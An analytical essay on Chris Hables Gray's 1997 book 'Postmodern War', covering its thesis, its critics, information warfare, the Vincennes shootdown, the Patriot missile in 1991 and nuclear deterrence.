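# Chris Hables Gray's "Postmodern War" (1997): its thesis, arguments and reception

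## The book and what it means by postmodern war

*Postmodern War: The New Politics of Conflict* (Guilford Press, 1997), by Chris Hables Gray, is a study of how war changed in the second half of the twentieth century. Gray argues that war became different in kind during the Second World War, that information has since become its most important military factor, and that modern weapons have made total war between great powers suicidal. He thinks war is now in a crisis that could end in two main ways. Either people will redefine the purpose of war so that simulation takes over its function, or the logic of real war will ultimately lead to genocide.

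Gray works in the cultural studies of science and technology, which examines research and machines as parts of a culture. He teaches at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and edited *The Cyborg Handbook*. *Postmodern War* seems to have grown out of his 1991 doctorate in Santa Cruz's History of Consciousness programme. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile, *Professor Chris Hables Gray*, gives the dissertation's title as "Computers as Weapons and Metaphors: The U.S. Military 1940–1990 and Postmodern War". Clay Spinuzzi's blog review, *Reading :: Postmodern War* (2010), says that Donna Haraway, a historian of science known for her writing on cyborgs, "apparently" directed it. Haraway was a professor in the programme, according to the author's note in her *Simians, Cyborgs, and Women* (1991), and Gray cites a personal communication from her dated 1991. These facts make her supervision plausible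 but do not establish it.

The book has an introduction and thirteen chapters in three parts, starting with the present. "The Present" has four chapters, including "Real Cyberwar" and "Computers at War: Kuwait 1991". "The Past" has five, which run from "The Art of War" through "Modern War" to "The Systems of Postmodern War". "The Future" has four, beginning with "The Cyborg Soldier" and ending with "War and Peace 2000". In the preface, Gray disputes the idea that history does not progress, which he calls a dogma of professional historians. He sees a kind of progress in history, but cautions that cancer progresses too.

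### Modern, total and postmodern war

Gray took the category of modern war from military historians, who, he writes, usually date it from the 1500s to the middle or late twentieth century. In *New and Old Wars*, Mary Kaldor (2012) explains that war as Europeans came to understand it took shape alongside the modern state, because rulers who wanted to fight had to raise taxes, borrow, regularise their armies and get rid of private ones. In the short essay *The Games of War*, Gray (2022) writes that modern war had rationalistic pretensions and a commitment to technological progress, and that its practitioners believed in decisive battle and in war as an extension of politics. That last idea comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist. Keith Dickson, in *War in (Another) New Context*, calls Clausewitz the prototypical modernist because he believed that careful analysis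 could find the basic elements of war even in its chaos.

In total war, a society uses all its means and treats the enemy's whole society as a target. Gray's examples come mostly from the Second World War: the destruction of Warsaw, Rotterdam and Coventry, then of Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Nazi death camps.

Postmodern war is Gray's name for the system of conflict that has existed since 1945, much of which does not involve fighting. The great powers work against each other through political struggle, economic competition and low-intensity conflict, which is fighting below the level of open war between regular armies, often by proxies. International tension feeds an arms race that keeps weapons development at a maximum, while direct combat between major powers stays at a minimum. The system also includes cold wars, which Gray defines, following the strategist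 Edward Luttwak, as international conflicts in which states use every means except overt military force. The contest between the United States and the Soviet Union was the most famous cold war, but Gray does not consider it the only one. He also thinks a high-intensity war could still break out at any time.

The date matters to Gray's argument because others put the break much later. In 1991 *Business Week* announced that the Persian Gulf conflict would mark the transition between two forms of war, citing its high-technology systems, computers and communications, and the role of politics and public relations. Gray answers that none of this was very different from Vietnam.

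Still, Gray's own account does not support so clean a break at 1945. He treats the Second World War as total in the fullest sense, but also sees the logic of war changing during it. In *Posthuman Soldiers in Postmodern War* (2003), he dated the spread of human-machine weapon systems, which he considers central to postmodern war, from 1939. The year 1945 is best read as the point when great powers could no longer use the old kind of war against each other, although the tools of the new kind were already in service.

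### Why "postmodern"

Gray gives two reasons for calling recent war "postmodern". First, historians already have a category called modern war, whose logic and culture changed significantly during the Second World War. What followed is related to modern war but different enough to need its own name. Second, critics had been describing postmodern art, literature, economics and philosophy for years, and Gray thinks their descriptions have enough in common with each other, and with recent war, to suggest that something systematic is going on. He admits that the term is complex and contradictory, and that people apply it unevenly. The common element he stresses is information, which he calls "the central sign of postmodernity" and also the most significant factor in war, though "hardly the only one".

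The chronological reason is easier to defend. It requires only a real break in the middle of the century, and the atomic bomb is a good candidate. The resemblance is harder to see. Dickson summarises postmodernism as a general rejection of belief in reason and progress, and doubt that objective truth exists. Armies that buy computers to see the battlefield more accurately do not obviously share that doubt. Gray's preface defends progress in history, which is also hard to reconcile with postmodernism, as Spinuzzi noticed.

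Gray lists more than twenty other names for postmodern war, including permanent war, technowar, computer war, imaginary war, hyperreal war, netwar and Third Wave War. He says that all of them have something to recommend them, but that none conveys how sweeping the change is. His first example of a label that falls short is "pure war", the title of a 1983 book by the French theorist Paul Virilio and Sylvère Lotringer. In *The Politics and Costs of Postmodern War in the Age of Bush*, Douglas Kellner describes pure war as a situation in which military technologies, and the technocratic system that comes with them, dominate every aspect of life.

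Gray agrees with part of this. He takes the epigraph of his first chapter from Virilio and Lotringer, and he accepts that war pervades Western culture, especially politics. It shapes the economy, sells products, helps to elect presidents and shifts ideas about men and women. But he objects to the word "pure". He argues that if any war was pure, it was the mass annihilation of civilians in the 1930s and 1940s. He calls what followed "very 'impure' war", because technoscience (science and technology seen as one enterprise, each driving the other) has made the pure form suicidal. The battles that still take place are confusing, distant and squalid, and they decide little.

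This describes the difference between 1944 and 1994 well, but it is a weaker criticism of Virilio than it seems. As Kellner explains it, Virilio's "pure war" refers to the grip of military technology on ordinary life, even in peacetime, while Gray uses the phrase to mean unrestrained killing. Virilio and Gray could both be right, since a society can prepare for war everywhere and all the time because it is afraid to fight one to the finish. Gray's stronger objection is that Virilio's term covers the preparation but not the small, dirty wars that continue regardless.

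### Five features

Gray sets out the distinguishing features of postmodern war on pages 169 and 170. Spinuzzi, who thought these pages among the best in the book, quotes five of the points. The illustrations below come mostly from elsewhere in Gray's work.

- Peace is now the main moral justification for war. In his first chapter Gray lists the reasons people give for fighting, from God and gold to oil and water, and "the need for peace itself" is among them. He adds that a good deal of military effort now goes into what governments label peacemaking.
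- War is becoming cyborgian, meaning that people and machines increasingly work as a single weapon system. Eurozine's *Cyborg soldiers and militarised masculinities* quotes Gray's definition of the cyborg soldier as a "juncture of ideals, metals, chemicals, and people". The category is broad: in his 2003 article it takes in pilots, the remote operators of machines, and even the clerks who serve military computers.
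- The battlefield has become a three-dimensional battlespace. Gray's opening scene gives a sense of how this looks from above. At the Bosnian peace talks in Dayton in 1995, American officials took the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian presidents into a room with a real-time three-dimensional map and "flew" them over the land in dispute. (The map, as French officials pointed out, had no data on who lived there.)
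- Many targets may not be attacked. The plainest case follows from what Gray says about nuclear weapons. In the Second World War both sides bombed each other's cities, whereas a nuclear power that struck a rival's capital today would risk its own destruction.
- Wars can only be won politically. "Hearts and minds cannot all be killed", Gray wrote in 2022, so an army has to win some of them over. That includes minds at home. He says the American military has recognised since its defeat in Vietnam that public debate is the first front it must win.

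Only the cyborgs and the battlespace are mainly about equipment. The other three concern what governments can justify, what they dare to destroy and what counts as winning. Together, those three describe fairly well the position of a nuclear-armed state that has to persuade its voters.

Gray's five features are less accurate as a description of how the people who did most of the killing in the wars of the 1990s fought. Kaldor, who used Bosnia as her main case, found that the fighters in what she calls new wars control territory by sowing "fear and hatred" and by expelling or murdering everyone of the wrong identity. Civilians are their principal target. Such wars are thoroughly political, but nobody in them is trying to win the other side's hearts and minds, and few targets are off limits. Gray knew about these wars. His book begins with Bosnia, and his 2003 article mentions a resurgence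 of irregular warriors whom many commentators describe as bestial. But his five features seem to reflect Washington's point of view, perhaps because the book began as a dissertation on the American military.

### Could the same wars be called modern?

Philip Hammond's *Media, War and Postmodernity* (2007) is the most direct challenge to the label. It argues that contemporary war is postmodern because Western societies have lost their grand narratives, the large shared stories, such as progress or national mission, that once gave politics a purpose. On this view, Western governments fight partly to recover a sense of meaning. Hammond finds real insights into the digital battlefield in the work of Gray and the international relations scholar James Der Derian. But he thinks their focus on technology leaves the link between war and postmodernity unclear and tends towards technological determinism,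 the belief that machines drive social change by themselves. Western armies are more high-tech than before, but Hammond sees this as no reason to call their wars postmodern, since one could just as logically call them modern. He cites Kevin Robins and Frank Webster, who in 1999 described the military's technophilia, its attachment to technology beyond what results justify, as the expression of a thoroughly rationalistic and technocratic attitude, which is a distinctly modern one.

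Some writers who use the term are open to this complaint. Kellner, who draws on Gray, says that the postmodernisation of war "pertains to the increasing displacement of humans by technology", but technology was also displacing humans in nineteenth-century weaving. The American strategist Steven Metz, whose work Dickson discusses, used "post-modern war" to mean war that differs from modern war mainly in the effects of globalisation and interconnectedness.

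Gray had partly answered Hammond's charge of determinism before Hammond made it. In the first chapter he writes, "More is happening to war than just high technology", and he says the same of computers, speed, cybernetics and the militarisation of information. His list of features supports this. The crude form of the charge is therefore wrong about Gray, and the sentence Hammond quotes to illustrate it is Der Derian's. A subtler form is right, because in Gray's account weapons are still what ended total war.

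Gray and his critics hardly disagree about technophilia. He traces the illusion that experts can manage war scientifically back to at least the 1500s, which makes it as old as modern war. Like his critics, he sees generals who expect computers to deliver a clean victory as thinking in a modern way. But Gray argues that these generals can no longer get the decisive battle they hope for against the enemies who matter most. This change in the situation of armies, rather than in their equipment, gives him a reason to say that modern war is over even though modern habits of mind survive.

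This does not give Gray a reason to prefer "postmodern" to every alternative. His own list includes Der Derian's "high modern war" and Haraway's "hypermodern war", which both imply that the modern period has intensified rather than ended. Gray rejects all the alternatives as too narrow, but these two are no narrower than his own term. Kaldor hesitated to use "post-modern" for the new wars. She thought it perhaps more apt than "private" or "informal", because it sets them apart from the wars of classical modernity. But others were using it for virtual war and war in cyberspace, and the wars she had seen contained much that was modern and even pre-modern. She also located the revolution in the social relations of warfare rather than in technology, which is close to what Gray says at his best.

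The term "postmodern war" is defensible as the name of a period, and Gray's remark about technology helps support that use. His case for grouping war with postmodern art and philosophy remains weak, because it relies mostly on information, which Hammond considers an insufficient link. Hammond connects war more closely to postmodern thought through the collapse of grand narratives, but his account covers a shorter period, that of the 1990s interventions and the War on Terror. Gray's postmodern war includes the whole of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow each still had a grand narrative.

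## Computers, information and the 1991 Gulf War

Gray's case for the word "postmodern" relies heavily on information. He thinks information has always been important in war and is now "the single most significant military factor", but he does not say that the side with more of it wins. In the same chapter he insists that war is not a science and that nobody can control it.

Gray reconciles these claims, which can seem contradictory, by treating interpretation as part of information. Otherwise, if information decides wars, an army that gathered enough of it should be able to control a war as an engineer controls a power station. In his view, the outcome of a war depends on what people take events to mean, above all politically, and he thinks the "metarules" that determine the winner come from these interpretations. He calls this the central insight of guerrilla war. An army may know the position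 of every enemy truck and still lose because the villagers have chosen the other side or voters at home no longer support the war.

### The quarrel with "cyberwar"

Gray was arguing against a fashionable idea of information war, which by the mid-1990s had made the cover of *Time* and been the subject of a Tom Clancy novel. He singles out *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993) by Arquilla and Ronfeldt, two analysts at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the American military. The paper defines cyberwar as conducting military operations "according to information-related principles". An army that fights this way tries to learn everything about its enemy while disrupting the communications, and even the military culture, through which the enemy knows itself. Arquilla and Ronfeldt compared it to a game of chess in which one player sees the whole board, the other sees only his own pieces, and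 the first can therefore win with fewer pieces.

Their model was the thirteenth-century Mongol army. By their account, some 125,000 Mongols defeated the Central Asian empire of Khwarizm, which had standing forces of nearly half a million. The Mongols bypassed the defended frontier and intercepted the messengers who rode between it and the capital. The shah took the silence as good news until a messenger got through and reported seeing a large Mongol army a day's march away.

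Gray thought cyberwar doctrine contained little that academics, science fiction writers and middle-ranking officers had not been discussing since the early 1980s. Some of it, he said, went back to Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese author of *The Art of War*. He accepted that war is largely a matter of information and its interpretation, but rejected the belief, which he also found in the doctrine, that experts can manage war scientifically.

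This criticism of Arquilla and Ronfeldt is only half fair. They readily admitted the historical precedents. They also wrote that cyberwar concerns organisation as much as technology, that an army might wage it with low technology, and that writers who expected robots and autonomous computers to fight future wars were mistaken. Their account of Vietnam closely resembles Gray's. In it, American analysts became so absorbed in computerised models and quantitative indicators of progress that they overlooked the "softer, subtler aspects of the war" where the enemy was winning. Excellent communications made things worse by tempting senior leaders to run battles from a distance.

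Spinuzzi complains that Gray also confuses Arquilla and Ronfeldt's "netwar" with network-centric warfare, the doctrine of linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one computer network. Netwar is a conflict over what a population knows, or thinks it knows, about itself and the world. Their example was American broadcasts to Cuba and the pro-Cuban support networks working in the other direction. The complaint is partly anachronistic, since "network-centric warfare" became a common phrase only in 1998, a year after Gray's book. But Gray does list netwar with cyberwar among the names for the new type of war, although Arquilla and Ronfeldt said that netwars are not real wars in the traditional sense.

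Gray has better reason to doubt their claim that dominance in command, communications and intelligence might by itself bring "consistent war-winning advantages". An information advantage lasts only until the enemy learns to copy it or get round it. In their own historical example, the Mamluks of Egypt stopped the Mongols by tracking their movements and sending messages by carrier pigeon, which was faster than the Mongols' riders.

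### Why more data does not bring control

Gray set out the theory behind his scepticism in *The Crisis of InfoWar* (1998), an essay for an arts festival. He argues that scientists understand matter and energy well but have no comparable understanding of information. Claude Shannon's laws concern the redundancy of signals and do not explain what information is. Theorists have mostly established limits. Gray cites Gödel's proof that formal systems are incomplete or inconsistent, its extension to computing machines by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and Gregory Bateson's conclusion that a part of a system cannot fully understand the whole. He adds that complex systems contain feedback, in which effects cause further effects, so a tiny difference at the start can grow into an enormous one. He concludes that nobody can control or even predict most complex systems,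 and that military doctrine almost entirely ignores this.

Much of the argument has little bearing on war. Kurt Gödel (Gray calls him Hans) showed that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, but this does not explain why generals lose track of enemy tanks. Heisenberg's principle has no practical effect on anything the size of a tank either. The point about feedback does apply to war, where, unlike in weather forecasting, an enemy also tries to make the predictions wrong.

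Even so, the argument proves less than Gray wants. Meteorologists cannot control the weather, and small errors ruin their forecasts after a couple of weeks, but tomorrow's forecast is still useful. A commander likewise gains from knowing what is over the next hill, even if nobody can say how the war will end. Gray's argument works against the hope of clearing away the "fog of war", the uncertainty that surrounds any battle. His *War and Information Technology*, written around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, describes an American military that thought new technology might disperse the fog and bring almost painless victories. The argument is much weaker against the more modest aim of being better informed than the enemy.

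Gray's practical objections are more convincing. Technology changes faster than any military can buy it, and the societies that depend most on information are the most vulnerable to attacks on it. He also claims that encryption always beats decryption, but codebreakers read Germany's Enigma traffic. He wrote that the American military had been trying since the 1970s to apply artificial intelligence to battle, with no success. That judgement has dated, since Ukrainian drones now use AI to complete an attack after a human operator has picked the target.

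*Postmodern War* opens its first chapter with the map at the Dayton peace talks, which shows how information can be powerful without giving much understanding. The map had no data on who lived where, which was largely what the armies had been fighting over. Gray says it worked anyway because the promise of total information, which many people equate with total power, was enough to convince the presidents. On this reading, the map persuaded them more as a display of American strength than as a source of knowledge.

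Gray's reading is clever, but it is a weak explanation of why the Bosnian war stopped. His main evidence is a boast by Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state. The presidents had other reasons to sign at Dayton. In the months before, NATO had bombed the Bosnian Serbs, and Croatian and Bosnian government troops had taken a good deal of territory from them.

### The cyborg soldier and the *Vincennes*

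In the weapon system that Gray calls a cyborg soldier, the machines sense, sort and display, the person interprets and authorises, and neither can do the job alone. Arquilla and Ronfeldt agreed with Gray on this point, since they also expected computers to amplify human abilities instead of replacing them. According to a review in *Publishers Weekly*, Gray sees the military's attachment to such technology as an effort to manage war scientifically while limiting casualties.

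Gray argues that nobody can judge whether a weapons technology "works" without considering the people who operate it, the doctrine they follow and the politics of the war. Gray therefore counts a failure through human error as a failure of the whole system, including its computers.

His main example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that Gray calls the most sophisticated computerised weapon system used in combat. His paper "AI at War: The Aegis System in Combat" examines the case. His later summary begins with the poorly designed interface in the ship's combat information centre. The crew had trained to fight the Soviet fleet and had never practised in airspace used by airliners. They expected an attack and misread the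 data to fit, an error known as scenario fulfilment. The ship had entered Iranian waters to chase small patrol boats, on a mission that Gray believes was meant to provoke Iran. Other American ships had identified the airliner correctly, but the *Vincennes* was in command because it had the best computers.

That last detail most undermines trust in technology, because the Navy's confidence in the better computer led it to put those with worse judgement in charge.

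The Navy's own investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, also blamed scenario fulfilment, but they concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while men in the combat centre reported that it was descending towards them. The investigators concluded that men under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they feared.

James Nugent takes the same position in a response published with Gray's summary. He points out that Aegis was not in automatic mode and did not decide to fire. He agrees with Gray about the interface and the training. But Gray also blames a jammed five-inch gun and the unreliable Phalanx, an automatic gun for last-ditch defence, and argues that the captain fired early because he could not trust the Phalanx at close range. Nugent replies that a warship engages an approaching aircraft as far away as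 it can, so the ship would have fired its missiles first even if every gun had worked. He adds that "AI at War" itself says the loss of the five-inch gun did not contribute. He also disputes Gray's political argument, since the clash began when Iranian boats fired on the ship's helicopter.

Nugent is right about the guns. His defence of Aegis is weaker, because it relies on the separation that Gray rejects. If a system tracks an airliner correctly but displays the result in a way that leads a frightened crew to read it as the opposite, it has not done what a navy needs.

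Others looked for the remedy outside the combat centre. In July 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* quoted Denny Smith, a congressman who had flown in Vietnam, who said the only certain way to identify a target was to send a pilot to look. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* as one of four case studies for a theory that traces military accidents to the way armed forces develop software.

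Gray's diagnosis recurs in Arquilla's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), which describes the bombing of an Iranian elementary school on the first day of the American air campaign that began that February. By his account, the AI targeting system used data from before the school opened, people approved the strike without anyone checking the latest satellite images, and 150 people died, 120 of them children. Arquilla, who co-wrote "Cyberwar Is Coming!", calls this a "terrible man-machine failure", which is almost exactly Gray's view of the *Vincennes*.

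### Kuwait, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. *A clean kill?* (Collins and Pinch, 2009) describes how the United States spent the next four months building up its forces in the region. In January 1991 an American-led coalition began a major air campaign. Iraq had one of the most sophisticated air defence systems in the world, according to Withington's *Electric Avenue*, and an electronic war against its radars and communications was a crucial part of the coalition's plan. In late February a ground offensive of about 100 hours drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

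Gray allowed that the Gulf War had broken some new ground. But his reply to *Business Week* that it resembled Vietnam is sound if it refers to the elements of the two wars. In Vietnam the Americans already had an electronic battlefield, computerised analysis in Washington and, by the end, laser-guided bombs, and they had certainly discovered the importance of public opinion.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt considered both Vietnam and the Gulf War turning points, and explained their very different results mainly by how the Americans used their information. In Vietnam President Johnson picked bombing targets himself, whereas in 1991 President Bush left tactics to his commanders. Helicopters struck Iraq's air defence controls at the start of the Gulf War, which helped leave the Iraqis fighting almost blind. Fewer than 20,000 Marines waiting on ships tied down about 125,000 Iraqi troops guarding against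 a landing. This explanation suits Gray better than *Business Week*'s because it gives organisation and deception as much credit as equipment.

Gray later wrote that there was a strong case that massive B-52 raids had shattered the main Iraqi army, and that the "smart" weapons were much less accurate than officials said. The first claim is plausible, since most of the bombs dropped in 1991 were unguided. He also wrote that the Patriot missiles "hit nothing". Citing the UN, aid organisations and a Harvard study, he wrote that the destruction of Iraq's infrastructure led to the deaths of 300,000 women and children. Any such figure is hard to attribute to the bombing alone, because Iraq was also under international sanctions.

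### The Patriot missile

In 1991 crews fired the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles at the Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq launched at Saudi Arabia and Israel. In February President Bush told workers at the Patriot's manufacturer that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged. An Army general later explained that "intercepted" meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

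By 1992 the estimates had fallen, and the Army claimed success in over 70 per cent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and over 40 per cent in Israel, based largely on damage on the ground and reports from Patriot units. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, graded the engagements by the quality of the evidence and found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent. Proof of success was weaker or missing for the other 91 per cent, but this did not show that those engagements had failed.

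*Placebo Defense* dates the first serious challenge to the Army's claims to late 1991, when a group of MIT physicists became involved. Theodore Postol and George Lewis went through television footage of the engagements frame by frame, checking where each Patriot exploded in relation to the Scud and whether the warhead carried on to the ground. They found no clear case of a destroyed warhead and thought the true success rate might be zero. The Patriot's defenders replied that news cameras record too few frames a second to show where such fast objects were at the moment of the explosion. Gray states the lowest estimate as fact when he writes that the Patriots "hit nothing".

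By Gray's own rule, though, a low hit rate does not settle whether the Patriot worked. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to a US Army history of the war, quotes General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, as saying that the missile's success "ensured [U.N.] coalition solidarity". Television viewers watched Patriots apparently stop Scuds while reporters commented live. According to *Placebo Defense*, officials used the claim that the Patriot was accurate to protect a story of triumph during the war, and others used it afterwards to justify spending on high-technology weapons. The missile was a political success regardless of what it hit, which makes it one of the best examples of Gray's thesis about information.

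The Patriot's worst failure fits Gray's argument less neatly. On 25 February 1991 a Scud struck a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers, after a Patriot battery failed to fire at it. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, and the computer cut them off after 24 bits, which lost about 0.000000095 of a second with each count. After the computer had run for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong part of the sky.

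*Machine Failing* blames the accident on a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors while the Patriot was in development. Because engineers already understood the problem, and restarting the computer would have cleared the error, it rejects the idea that the accident was "normal", meaning a failure that complex, tightly connected systems sooner or later produce. The accident counts against Gray's broad claim that complex systems defy control, since better management could have saved those soldiers. But it supports his narrower rule about context, because the software failed when crews ran it for far longer than its designers had expected.

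In April 1991, Gene Rochlin and Chris Demchak asked a similar question about the whole American force. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration had chosen to buy high-technology conventional weapons, even if that meant smaller stockpiles and reserves, and supporters of that policy said the 100-hour ground war had vindicated it. Rochlin and Demchak argued that such equipment needs a large and skilled support network, and that conditions in the Gulf had been unusually favourable to it. The coalition had months to bring in spare parts and technicians, and Iraq did nothing to stop it.

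### The case for a new kind of war

The best argument against Gray is that bombing could now achieve far more. To be 90 per cent sure of hitting a target of 60 by 100 feet, American crews needed an estimated 9,070 unguided bombs in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam. One or two laser-guided bombs were often enough. Malkasian writes that for forty years air power had not been the decisive arm, because substantial ground forces had always been needed, and that the Gulf War dramatically changed this verdict. The elements of this kind of warfare may have been present in Vietnam, but laser-guided bombs arrived only in the last years of that war, while the air force that fought in the Gulf was built around precision.

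Observers outside the United States also saw the war as a break with earlier warfare. Coller, a Royal Air Force officer, notes that to Russian observers it seemed to confirm a Soviet prediction from the early 1980s of a "military-technical revolution" in computers and sensors. Middle East Quarterly's *Expert Witness* (1994) discusses the memoir of Christopher Bellamy, a British defence correspondent who saw 1991 as both the last set-piece confrontation and the first war of computer-ordered battles.

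Bloomgarden and Conetta discuss the more careful view of the strategist Eliot Cohen, who thought the war strongly suggested a fundamental change in warfare, but one that fell short of a military revolution. A revolution would need mature technologies, their integration into new systems, and suitable ways of operating and organising. Bloomgarden and Conetta also distinguish the effects of new technology in one war from a general change in what armies can accomplish.

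There is strong evidence that computers and information affected the 1991 Gulf War, and Gray underrates it in his comparison with Vietnam. The evidence that they changed war in general is more mixed. Arquilla argues that bombing Iraq's cities and infrastructure did little to help the ground forces, who were manoeuvring well without it. Iraq was also fighting in open desert, without nuclear weapons or the backing of a great power.

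Precision did not settle what the war was for, either. In *The Perfect Enemy*, the political scientist John Mueller argues that the planners failed to follow one of their own central precepts by "leaving the endgame to the end". The coalition freed Kuwait in six weeks but left Saddam Hussein in power, and twelve years later an American-led army invaded Iraq to remove him.

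## Why Gray thinks total war has become impossible

The Gulf War stayed limited largely because the governments that fought Iraq had limited aims. Gray thinks great powers have a harsher reason to limit their wars with one another. If they fought as they did between 1939 and 1945, but with today's weapons, neither side would survive.

### The argument

In his 1998 essay, Gray describes modern war as an industrial and scientific system "whose goal was effective total war". The Second World War came closest to that goal. Bomber fleets targeted whole cities, and Gray considers the firestorms of Dresden and Tokyo as destructive as the atomic bombings. He therefore classes the war as fundamentally modern, up to and including Hiroshima, even though its computers, atomic bombs and strategic bombing also belong to the postmodern war that followed.

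Nuclear weapons then made total war self-defeating. The American strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that an army had usually needed to beat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A country with nuclear missiles can lose every battle and still destroy the winner. Gray calls it a central paradox of contemporary war that states spent four centuries learning to fight total war and then could not pursue it at its highest level without "a real apocalypse". He extends the argument to chemical and biological weapons, but the case that starting such a war is suicidal depends mostly on nuclear weapons.

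Great powers still have quarrels, which they pursue through proxies, low-intensity conflict and economic competition, and they keep inventing weapons. Figures in Mary Kaldor's essay for the American Social Science Research Council support the point about weapons. World military spending fell by a third in the decade after 1989. American military spending in 2000, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, was about what it had been in 1980, but spending on military research was 47 per cent higher in real terms.

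In *There Will Be War!* (1994), an article on military science fiction, Gray called the shift from the quest for total war to limited wars the "single most important difference" between modern and postmodern war. *Postmodern War* (1997) gave more prominence to information.

Gray's date of 1945 is too early for the second step. Chin (2024), in *The Nuclear Revolution and the Rise of Postmodern War*, notes that the firebombing of Tokyo killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, against 66,000 at Hiroshima, and that some scholars think the crucial change came with the hydrogen bomb. The first one, tested in 1952, yielded ten megatons, roughly 500 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so using them in 1948 would have been an atrocity but hardly suicidal. The argument depends on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, which was not the case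 until about 1960.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

In 2022 Gray wrote that weapons of mass destruction had "made total war impossible". Taken literally, this contradicts the book's first chapter, where he says that large-scale war "could always break out". He repeated that warning in 2024 in *Military AI Sacred Violence and the War in the Middle East*, published in Daily Kos, and judged the world as close to "full war" as it had been in his 70 years.

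Gray does not seem to mean that total war has become unlikely. He gives no odds, and he thinks people are too relaxed about the danger. The book reproduces a Christmas card from a journal for American missile crews, with an intercontinental missile as its centrepiece. Gray comments that so many Christmases have passed under this threat that few people now fear it, and he does not think this is rational.

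Gray's text best supports a third reading, that total war can no longer serve a rational purpose. He calls it "suicidal" in the book, and in 1994 he called war "profoundly nonsensical" for the same reason. Such a war could still happen, because people do pointless things.

Although nobody can gain from fighting a nuclear war, a government can gain a good deal from threatening one, and deterrence depends on such threats. What counts as rational also depends on what people want. Gray warned in 1998 that some fundamentalist movements believed in an apocalypse and now had the technical means to cause one. The prospect of suicide would not necessarily stop them.

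### What Gray adds to Brodie

Strategists had worked out most of this long before Gray. Bernard Brodie, whom Zellen describes as a key architect of American nuclear strategy, wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the chief purpose of armed forces, until then to win wars, must now be to avert them. By the mid-1950s he was arguing that the hydrogen bomb meant wars had to be kept limited. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder explained that a nuclear stalemate could encourage small wars, since each side could start one trusting the other not to escalate. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Regional Conflict* (1991), a study that the Pentagon later released, observed that guerrillas and terrorists can fight "in the teeth of nuclear weapons".

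Gray's own contribution is his account of how armed forces responded after losing their main purpose, winning great wars. He sees the decades after 1945 as a "desperate search for ways to 'save' war". His examples are game theory and crisis management, the electronic battlefield in Vietnam, low-intensity conflict doctrine, the Star Wars missile shield and information war. This helps to explain why the military's technophilia survives so many disappointments, since each new system offers another chance to make war usable. Gray also criticizes Brodie's profession. He accepts the strategists' premise about nuclear weapons but lists their game theory among the illusions.

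Gray also avoids the old mistake of expecting new weapons to end war. His 1994 article recalls that Robert Fulton, the steamship inventor, claimed his inventions would make war obsolete. In 1922 Thomas Edison said that continued experiment would make war "unthinkable, and therefore impossible". Gray's argument resembles Edison's, applied to more powerful weapons, but instead of peace he expected generals and engineers to look for a way round the problem, as they then did.

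The political scientist John Mueller thinks nuclear weapons were hardly needed to keep the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. Game Theory 101's *Is War Obsolete?* summarises his case by saying that a fall from a twenty-storey building is worse than one from a ten-storey building, but a sensible person avoids both. If Mueller is right, Gray has identified the wrong cause. But the First World War was already comparable to the ten-storey fall, and Europe went to war again twenty years later. The United States also came out of the Second World War richer and more powerful than it went in, which no country could expect from a nuclear exchange.

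### Accidents, proliferation and unprotected states

Gray's argument concerns the purposes of war, so it does not rule out a total war started by mistake. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. It had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. Five years later the crew of the *Vincennes*, also under pressure, believed in an attack that was not happening. Gray insists that nobody can manage war, so he needs to explain why the great powers have avoided a nuclear one for so long, and luck must be part of the explanation.

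The spread of weapons adds to the danger. Gray writes that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have reached dozens of states and "even grouplets", though only nine states have nuclear ones. According to the *Publishers Weekly* review, he thinks it highly probable that someone will use weapons of mass destruction in a regional or terrorist conflict. Yet Spinuzzi complains that Gray scoffs at the threat from Third World countries and treats it as an excuse for larger military budgets, and he cites the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. Gray could consistently believe both that the weapons are spreading and that the Pentagon exaggerates the danger to Americans. But a threat used to justify spending can still be real, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb nine years after the book came out.

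So far the newer nuclear states have mostly behaved in line with Gray's argument. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought each other in Kashmir the next year, but they confined the fighting to a stretch of mountains.

The largest gap in the argument is war in which one or both sides lack nuclear weapons. Between 1980 and 1988 Iran and Iraq bombarded each other's cities, Iraq used poison gas on a large scale, and hundreds of thousands of people died. Neither government risked nuclear retaliation from the other. The argument also doesn't rule out total war by a great power against a state without nuclear weapons. According to *When the Algorithm Becomes the Alibi* (2026), American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. That campaign was far from total war, but for reasons other than fear of an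 Iranian bomb.

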